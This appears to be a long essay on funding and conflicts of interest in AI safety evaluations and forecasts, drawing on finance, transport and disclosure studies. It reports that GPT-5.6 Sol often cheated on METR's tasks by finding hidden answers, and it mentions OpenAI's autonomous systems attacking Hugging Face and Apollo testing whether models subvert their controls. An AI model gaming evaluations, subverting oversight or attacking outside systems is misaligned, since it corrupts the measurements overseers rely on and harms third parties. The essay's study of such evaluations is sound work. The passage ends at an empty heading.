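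Anthropic's claim and METR's estimate may also measure different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) presents Anthropic's claim as a comparison between its research with AI and the same research without it. METR compared the recent pace with the past and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Suppose the pace doubled from 1 to 2. Without AI's 80% share of the increase, it would be 1.2, so AI would be making research only about 1.7 times as fast even though the pace had doubled. METR's estimate is also for October, three months after the period that Anthropic's report covers.

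### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

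Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This reason is plausible, and someone worried about AI might share it. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the real reason for any particular deletion.

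The redactions could have made the evidence that AI R&D is accelerating look weaker than it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz infers that METR saw stronger evidence than it could publish. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) METR is more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

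Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion, so nobody outside the company knows whether the result would have embarrassed it. A drug company that abandons a trial leaves a similar gap in the evidence, although METR did tell readers that the check had been planned.

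METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and criticised them anyway. This is to METR's credit, but an assessor with less money or a weaker reputation might have kept quiet.

Anthropic's control was even broader in October, when METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, the review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review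 of the August report itself, but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that it also used to test its own models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts AI progress, released the benchmark of several hundred original problems in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models then available solved fewer than 2% of the set. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Many people took this as a sign that AI was improving much faster than they had expected.

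Epoch had not yet told the public that OpenAI had paid for the work. Its contract barred it from revealing the funding until around the time of o3's launch, when it added an acknowledgement to its paper. The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 after a post on the forum LessWrong. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that this was a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

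OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and their solutions. It had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, but outsiders could not check this. Even if OpenAI did not train its models on the problems, its staff could have learned from them what kinds of mathematics to train the models on.

Epoch responded by withholding the solutions to about fifty problems from the developer. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions its developer has seen than on the others, the developer may have used those solutions. With only about fifty such problems, the comparison would probably detect a gap as large as 25% versus 10%, but a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

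OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch tested it. The model solved about 10% of the problems, less than half of OpenAI's December figure.

Several innocent explanations could account for the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. OpenAI tested an earlier version of o3 with much more computing power, and tuned the version it released for everyday use and speed. It may also have given the model better software for working through problems. OpenAI's December chart included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later found, but most people remembered the higher one.

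OpenAI's score also came from a set of 180 problems, while Epoch's came from a later set of 290. This can't explain the whole difference if the larger set contained the smaller one. A model that solved 25% of the 180 problems would have solved 45. Even if it failed every added problem, it would score about 16% on the larger set, still above Epoch's score. The version of the model or the amount of computing it used probably mattered too.

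The gap therefore shows how much a developer's choice of test conditions can affect a headline score, not that OpenAI trained on the problems or misreported its result. OpenAI wanted the model to look capable here, but a developer testing for dangerous abilities would usually want a low score. To make a model look safe, it could allow less computing than it would when trying to impress customers.

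Epoch had taken OpenAI's money and still published a score far below OpenAI's, which counts against the simple theory that assessors favor their funders. But by then the funding was public and many people were watching Epoch, so it had a strong reason to show its independence. The secrecy did its damage earlier, when people had to interpret the December score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the problems and seen many of the answers.

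### OpenAI's approval of METR's findings

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR understood informally that the team would look for confidential information and wouldn't judge METR's conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

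The results show how much could depend on such a right. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by finding a hidden answer. The horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
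|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR published all three estimates and considered none of them a robust measurement. A less careful assessor could, without lying, have reported only the lowest, which comes from METR's standard method. METR concluded that the model didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. An assessor whose own measurement fails may therefore have to rely on measurements from the developer.

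### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. He made the promise after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders needed access equivalent to that of employees, because tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems that arose earlier in development.

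The agreements OpenAI announced in November are narrower, with a separate task for each assessor. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed. Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models and publish some of its findings.

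Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that an internal model deceived its users and a released model didn't, the public would read only about the released model. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but outsiders wouldn't know what the committee had read.

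OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control and can disclose whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or go directly to the committee. These rights don't force OpenAI to reveal anything, but Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

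Apollo's terms usefully limit redaction. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Unfavourable findings will often depend on confidential evidence, however, so OpenAI could still ask for that evidence to be removed. Apollo could then explain how much the redaction had weakened its case.

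Apollo can report what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a safety check, Apollo would have to find records of the omission or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that it had. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but also gives it some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

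Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the pilot's narrow scope. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Talking to employees matters because they can point out what an assessor has failed to ask about. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial, which might discourage employees with complaints from getting in touch.

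OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims. Starting cautiously with a pilot is reasonable, since six outsiders with full access could leak valuable secrets. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why Altman had promised more two months earlier.

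Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. An inconclusive report would be accurate, but OpenAI could still say that outsiders had looked and found no proof of danger. To prevent this, Apollo would need to state clearly that it had lacked the access to find such proof.

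### Evidence for and against a lean

The best evidence of a lean toward reassurance is Anthropic's public wording on research speed, which was more reassuring than its private estimate. Redactions could hide a stronger lean, but they don't always remove anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

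Other evidence suggests that developers don't always report as little risk as possible. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a filter meant to catch requests about chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months. It could have left out both facts if it had only wanted to look safe.

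These admissions don't rule out a smaller bias. If the risk had really risen to "moderate", a change from "very low" to "low" would still understate it. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually careful about safety, and candour about modest risks may help its reputation. To measure any bias, researchers would need an independent estimate of the true risk, which nobody has.

Anthropic's wording on research speed also changed within three months. Cotra notes that by early November the company had stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This may reflect continued progress, since the August safety report covered models only up to July 15. The company also had different incentives in the two documents. Investors can sue over a misleading securities filing, and they might welcome news that AI is speeding up the company's work, whereas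 in a safety report the same news is a warning. A developer's financial interest therefore doesn't always favour a low estimate.

### Why METR's criticism reveals little about paid assessors

METR's reviews show that an assessor can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it in public. They can't show whether a paid assessor would do the same, because METR doesn't take fees. To find out, readers would need a paid assessor's review of the same Anthropic reports, written with the same access.

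Even a visible difference between paid and unpaid reviews could mislead. Suppose a developer pays for ten reviews and publishes the seven favourable ones but not the three critical ones. Paid assessors would look much softer than METR even if all of them had been honest, because the developer chose which reviews to publish.

Developers also choose their assessors. Anthropic gave METR extensive access although METR had already criticised its reasoning, which suggests that the company was willing to accept more criticism. A developer with more to hide could hire someone other than METR. The public reviews may therefore come from the developers and assessors least likely to have a problem.

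OpenAI's pilot also won't settle whether payment affects evaluators' findings, although it includes organisations with different rules about payment. Transluce is working without a fee, while Apollo normally charges a market rate. If Transluce's report is harsher than Apollo's, payment could be the reason, but so could the differences in the questions they are investigating, the access they have and the length of time they are given.

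## Forecasts of AI capability and risk

An outside assessor with enough access can repeat a safety evaluation because the model already exists, but nobody can check a forecast that way. If a developer predicts in 2026 that AI will do most of the company's research by 2030, critics may have to wait four years to prove the prediction wrong, and by then lawmakers and investors will have acted on it.

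Some forecasts never resolve. A developer might estimate that releasing a model without safeguards would carry a 5% chance of a mass-casualty attack, and then add the safeguards. If no attack follows, nobody learns whether 5% was right. A warning can also prompt precautions that later make it look exaggerated.

Forecasters also choose which question to answer, and that choice can affect how fast progress appears. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress. Someone who published only the fourth would have reported a true result but led readers to expect slower progress. METR (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures of about four times the productivity and eight times as many merged lines of code for its Mythos Preview model. METR urged caution about the first figure and noted that the second is hard to translate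 into research progress. A forecast that starts from the eightfold figure will reach any milestone sooner than one that starts from the fourfold figure.

### Which way a developer's interest pulls

A company that pays for a drug trial wants the drug to do well. An AI developer's interest in a forecast is less consistent, because a prediction that AI will soon automate research can both attract investors and alarm regulators. Critics have accused developers of both overstating and understating AI's capabilities and risks.

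Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that companies exaggerate what AI can do in order to sell it. They consider warnings of catastrophe part of the same hype, because these also make the technology sound powerful. The best reply is that outsiders have recently underestimated AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team did not expect much acceleration before it estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Someone who dismissed the developers' predictions as sales talk would have been less accurate than someone who believed them. This doesn't show that developers don't exaggerate in general, because a company that always predicts rapid progress will be right whenever progress is rapid.

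The opposite accusation is that developers play down harm. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on WIRED's reporting, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague also left. Anonymous sources said OpenAI had become warier of publishing work on job losses and preferred findings such as a report that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reportedly answered to its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who is known for damage control.

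OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it was also expected to "take agency for the outcomes". An employee could take that as a promise to fix problems or as a reason to hold back bad news. Neither article identifies a forecast that OpenAI withheld, and the dispute was about jobs, not catastrophe. Outsiders also have no equivalent of the FDA's files to search for missing studies.

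A third accusation is that a developer exaggerates danger to win rules that hurt its competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The argument is that a rich developer can afford a safety department and a start-up can't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a California law, SB 53, that exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. This is a good answer about start-ups but a weaker one about large rivals, which might find the same rules more expensive than Anthropic does. Sacks had interests too, as a venture capitalist working for an administration that wanted less state regulation of AI.

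A critic can find a motive for almost any forecast after the fact, by calling a high one hype and a low one reassurance. For a fair test, researchers have to specify, before looking at the forecasts, whether high or low ones would benefit the funder. They have been able to do this in finance and transport, where the funder's interest was easier to identify and the outcomes were known.

### Analysts who covered their own bank's clients

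When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it hires an investment bank as lead underwriter to manage the sale. The bank's analysts then advise investors on whether to buy the shares. The bank wants the company's next deal, and in the 1990s analysts who brought in such business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who didn't. An internal Morgan Stanley memo, reported in 1992, set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

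Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999) followed 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. It found 214 "buy" recommendations made within a year of the IPO and compared those from the lead underwriter with those from other firms. The returns below are relative to shares in companies of similar size.

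| | Recommended by the lead underwriter | Recommended by another firm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Average return in the 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Average return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Average return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did 18 percentage points worse than those recommended by outside analysts. Underwriters examine a company closely before selling its shares, so their analysts might have known more, but if that had been the main effect, their picks should have done better. Returns before the recommendations suggest that underwriters recommended shares when the price needed support. The difference in returns between the two groups in the three days around the recommendation was small enough to be due to chance.

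The most useful comparison was between each bank's recommendations of its own clients and its recommendations of other companies. At 12 of 14 banks, the recommended shares did better when another bank had underwritten them. If the underwriting relationship had made no difference, 12 or more of the 14 banks would show this pattern less than 1% of the time. Lack of skill doesn't explain the difference, because the same banks picked better among companies that weren't their clients.

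The analysts may have been sincere. A bank may win a client because it honestly thinks more highly of the company than its rivals do, and its analysts may become attached to a company they helped to sell. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals about the cause, and 23 of the 26 who answered blamed strategic behaviour rather than honest overvaluation. Ten of the 13 investment bankers agreed, against their own interest, but a poll is weak evidence of the analysts' motives.

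Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that stock analysts gave higher ratings when their employers had larger conflicts of interest, but that prices and trading volumes reacted as if investors had allowed for this. Share performance in the year after a rating change was unrelated to the size of the conflict. Readers of AI forecasts would find it harder to make that allowance, because they may not know in which direction the conflict biases the forecast.

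### The settlement that made banks buy independent research

In 2003, American regulators settled with ten large banks and brokers over misleading research. In *Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement*, SEC chairman William Donaldson (2003) gave senators the example of Jack Grubman, a star analyst who allegedly rated a company a "buy" the same day he emailed colleagues that it was a "pig". The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges.

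The settlement separated research from investment banking. Bankers could no longer evaluate analysts or influence their pay, and the two departments needed separate budgets and managers. Every quarter, each firm had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts, so that outsiders could compare them with what happened.

The firms also had to spend $432.5 million over five years on outside research and offer it to their customers. Each firm had to contract with at least three independent providers, and an independent consultant had the final say over what to buy, so the banks paid for forecasts without controlling the purchase. Merrill Lynch's providers included Morningstar and BNY Jaywalk, according to WatersTechnology's *Banks Choose Independent Providers*.

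Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that the banks' own optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative after the settlement and related rules. Analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it favourably, though they still avoided negative ratings. However, neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative, and investors learned less from recommendations overall. Many firms had also replaced five-step rating scales with three-step ones, which allow less detail.

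The loss of good analysts may have contributed to worse forecasts. The new rules stopped banks from using investment banking revenue to pay for research, and *Regulations and Brain Drain* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that star analysts at investment banks became more likely to leave the profession or join investment funds. Removing a conflicted source of funding can reduce bias but still make forecasts worse if no other funding replaces it.

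Congress later asked its Government Accountability Office (GAO) how well the reforms had worked. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012) concluded that the studies it reviewed generally associated the reforms with better recommendations, and independent monitors found that the firms were mostly complying. In 2010 a court removed many of the settlement's terms at the firms' request, mostly where similar industry rules existed. The SEC has since agreed to ease the remaining restrictions, according to StarCompliance's *SEC Eases Long-Standing Global Research Settlement Restrictions*.

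This is encouraging evidence for separating forecasters from salespeople. However, Kadan and colleagues studied the banks' own analysts, so their results are poor evidence about the $432.5 million of research the banks had to buy. The reforms also came just after the dot-com crash, which would have made analysts more pessimistic anyway.

### Rail passengers and road traffic

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 27 rail projects and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Rail lines carried on average about 51% fewer passengers than forecast, and nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high. Roads carried on average 9.5% more traffic than forecast.

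Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but their errors went both ways and largely cancelled out, whereas most of the rail errors favoured building the line. Rail promoters often compete for scarce public money and need a high passenger forecast to get it. People familiar with the rail projects named deliberate slanting as one of the main causes of the errors.

Honest mistakes could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose ten cities commission unbiased forecasts and the government funds the three rail lines with the most expected passengers. Those three forecasts will tend to be too high, so the finished lines will tend to carry fewer passengers than forecast even though nobody cheated. Rail demand may also be harder to predict than road traffic. The comparison can't separate these causes because Flyvbjerg and colleagues didn't assign forecasters to different funders.

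The forecasts also failed to improve over the thirty years studied, even though anyone could count the passengers on a finished line. Planners had little to lose from a wrong forecast when the count came years after construction began, and an AI developer whose 2030 forecast fails will be in much the same position.

### Who makes AI forecasts and who pays

Developers forecast their own progress, and a few small nonprofits do most of the detailed public forecasting outside them.

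| Forecaster | What it produces | Who pays | Tie to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Predictions about their own models and research | The company and its investors | They are forecasting their own business |
| Epoch AI | Trend studies and benchmarks | Coefficient Giving and other donors, and clients | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Surveys and tournaments of experts and skilled forecasters | Grants, including from Coefficient Giving | A co-founder once advised OpenAI |
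| METR | Time horizons and estimates of how fast AI research is accelerating | Foundations, individual donors and some government money | Free tokens and access |
| AI Futures Project | Dated scenarios, such as *AI 2027* | Donations and grants | Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI |

None of the nonprofits depends mainly on developers' fees. But Coefficient Giving supports two of them, and its main donors include Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. If its grantees agree, their views shouldn't count as fully independent, because a funder worried about AI may choose forecasters who share that worry.

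Forecasters need data, and AI developers hold most of it. Even an independently funded forecaster may have to rely on whatever numbers a company decides to release.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts.

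*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. They give the model some text, record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token, which is 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability is about 50%. He also thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable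 as soon as 2027.

Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to the models' scores, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the newer rate, compared with more than three years at the older one.

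METR took no money from OpenAI for this calculation, but OpenAI chose almost all of its inputs. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI also decided which models to include and didn't show how much computing power each had used, which Raschka would have liked to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set was small. OpenAI had also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for that.

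The timing of the release also matters. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses even though they came out almost three years apart. If OpenAI had published the same chart in January 2026, forecasters would have seen a long plateau and might have concluded that AI progress had stalled. But the models had become much more capable through later stages of training, whose effects this loss doesn't measure.

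In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation for the steep rise in METR's chart. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so the sudden improvement could be the company fixing its problems and applying two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the line would soon flatten. METR would need several more models, or comparable data from other developers, to tell a catch-up from a lasting acceleration.

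On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Companies use different test text and different tokens, so the shapes of the two curves are more comparable than their heights. A month earlier, METR had seen Anthropic's internal pretraining metrics while estimating the company's speed-up, but Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence.

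OpenAI said it published the data to help developers agree on safety standards, and Pachocki acknowledged that the data would also help competitors. The release probably weakened OpenAI's competitive position somewhat, but it also signaled to investors that progress was accelerating. Pachocki proposes that developers set common limits on loss and wait at each one until they can monitor their models better. If they did, a low score would become a reason to delay instead of an advertisement, and a company that chose its own test text could gain by choosing harder text.

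Cunningham, who left OpenAI's economic research team, now works at METR and contributed to its analysis of OpenAI's data. A former employee may understand the company better than other outsiders do and may also hold a grievance against it. METR published its method, so readers can check the arithmetic but not OpenAI's measurements.

### Scoring forecasts by who paid

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For each question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

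Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The Brier score is a poor detector of funding bias, because squaring removes the direction of the error. Signed error keeps it:

signed error = average of (forecast − outcome)

Suppose that 20% of the events in a set of questions happen. Three forecasters each give the same answer to every question:

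| Forecast on every question | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 30% | +0.10 | 0.17 |

The first forecaster understates the risk by half and the third overstates it by half, yet they have the same Brier score, which is only 0.01 worse than the unbiased forecaster's. If a developer had paid for the first set of forecasts, only the signed error would show that they understated the risk.

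Detecting that lean takes many questions. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 10% chance, two should happen on average. If the true chance is 20%, four should happen on average, but four or more would happen 13% of the time even if 10% were right. Researchers would need about 86 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Those 86 questions would have to be independent, but questions about AI rarely are. Ten questions about ten benchmarks may all depend on whether one company releases its next model on time. If questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, researchers would need about 470 questions in total.

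Errors in forecasts of catastrophes are much harder to detect. If a developer put the annual chance of a disaster at 1% and it was really 2%, researchers would need about 980 independent years of data to detect the error with the same reliability. If the figures were 0.1% and 0.2%, they would need about 9,900 years. Society would presumably intervene after the first disaster or two, if it were still able to. Nobody will ever be able to establish from outcomes alone that a developer's estimate of extinction risk was half the true value.

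Forecasters can be scored on smaller events that resolve sooner, such as benchmark results and security incidents. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people with strong forecasting records gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, against 3% among AI experts. Those forecasts can't be checked yet, but some of the tournament's other questions have resolved. The skilled forecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups' estimates were too low on that question, although no developer paid them to guess low. Researchers studying funding bias would therefore need to include forecasters without developer funding for comparison, or they could blame funding for an error that everyone made.

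A comparison group also helps with questions that never resolve. If two forecasters answer the same question, the difference between their signed errors equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels out. Researchers could therefore repeat Murrie's experiment with forecasters instead of forensic experts and ask both groups about a catastrophe in 2040. They could measure the effect of the payer as soon as they had the forecasts, but they wouldn't learn which group was closer to the truth.

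Researchers could also compare forecasts made by the same organisation, as Michaely and Womack compared recommendations made by the same bank. An organisation that forecasts several developers' models might predict greater capabilities or lower risks for the models of a developer that pays it than for the others.

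## Whether disclosing the funding helps

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest because it takes only a sentence and leaves the funding unchanged, but in experiments neither of its two expected benefits has been reliable. Supporters expect that readers who know who paid can discount the finding, and that assessors may be more careful if they know readers will see the statement.

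### Coins in a jar

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both ideas in one experiment with 147 students. Some students estimated the value of jars of coins after a brief look at each from a few feet away. Others, acting as advisers, could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser suggested values to an estimator.

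Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but the others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators with these conflicted advisers learned how their adviser earned money.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator told |
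|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Disclosure increased the bias in the advice by an average of $4.00. Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 for those who didn't. This extra discount of $2.67 was too small to offset the extra $4.00 of bias, so disclosure left estimators earning less and advisers earning more.

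The advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.68 more than the advisers who gained from accuracy, and their estimators guessed $3.93 more than the other advisers' estimators. The estimators therefore corrected for only about half of the conflict's effect, even though they knew which way it biased the advice.

An adviser who discloses a conflict might exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect listeners to apply. They might also feel that a listener who has been warned can look after themselves. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, found in further experiments that people consider slanted advice more acceptable when the listener knows about the conflict. An AI assessor who has told readers about a developer's free tokens might likewise feel less need to prove their independence by running one more attack.

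The students who gave advice in the jar experiment had no reputation to protect and no professional code, and the estimators they advised had no chance to learn from being misled. An assessor who publishes under their own name has more to lose, so the experiment probably overstates how much disclosure would worsen AI assessments. Its finding about readers is harder to dismiss, because people who read a system card also can't tell how much to discount its claims.

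### Doctors and journal reviewers

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) studied more expert readers in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody as the funder.

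The doctors trusted the rigorous trials more, and they trusted a trial less if a company had paid for it. The odds that a doctor would be more willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with NIH funding, and about a third lower than with no funding statement.

The doctors in the study discounted rigorous company trials about as heavily as weak ones. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, objected in an editorial, *Believe the Data*, that readers should judge a trial by its design and conduct. But a doctor reading one excellent company trial can't tell whether the company left disappointing ones unpublished, so some discount is reasonable even for good work. The study can't show whether the doctors' discount was the right size, because the drugs were hypothetical.

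Disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes doesn't change how readers judge a paper. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (Leslie John and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with more than 800 reviewers at a journal of emergency medicine. Half of them received the authors' full conflict of interest statements before reviewing a paper. They rated the papers' overall quality at 2.74 out of 5, and the other reviewers rated it at 2.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statements made no significant difference even for papers whose authors had conflicts. Yet most of the reviewers surveyed said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them.

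The two studies asked for different judgements. A reviewer can think a paper is well done and still doubt its conclusion. A reviewer with a whole manuscript also has much more information than a doctor with a short summary. An official who reads one page about an AI model is more like the doctor, while a researcher who works through METR's full report is more like the reviewer. The investors in Agrawal and Chen's study, who seemed to allow for analysts' conflicts, had their own money at stake.

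### When disclosure improves advice

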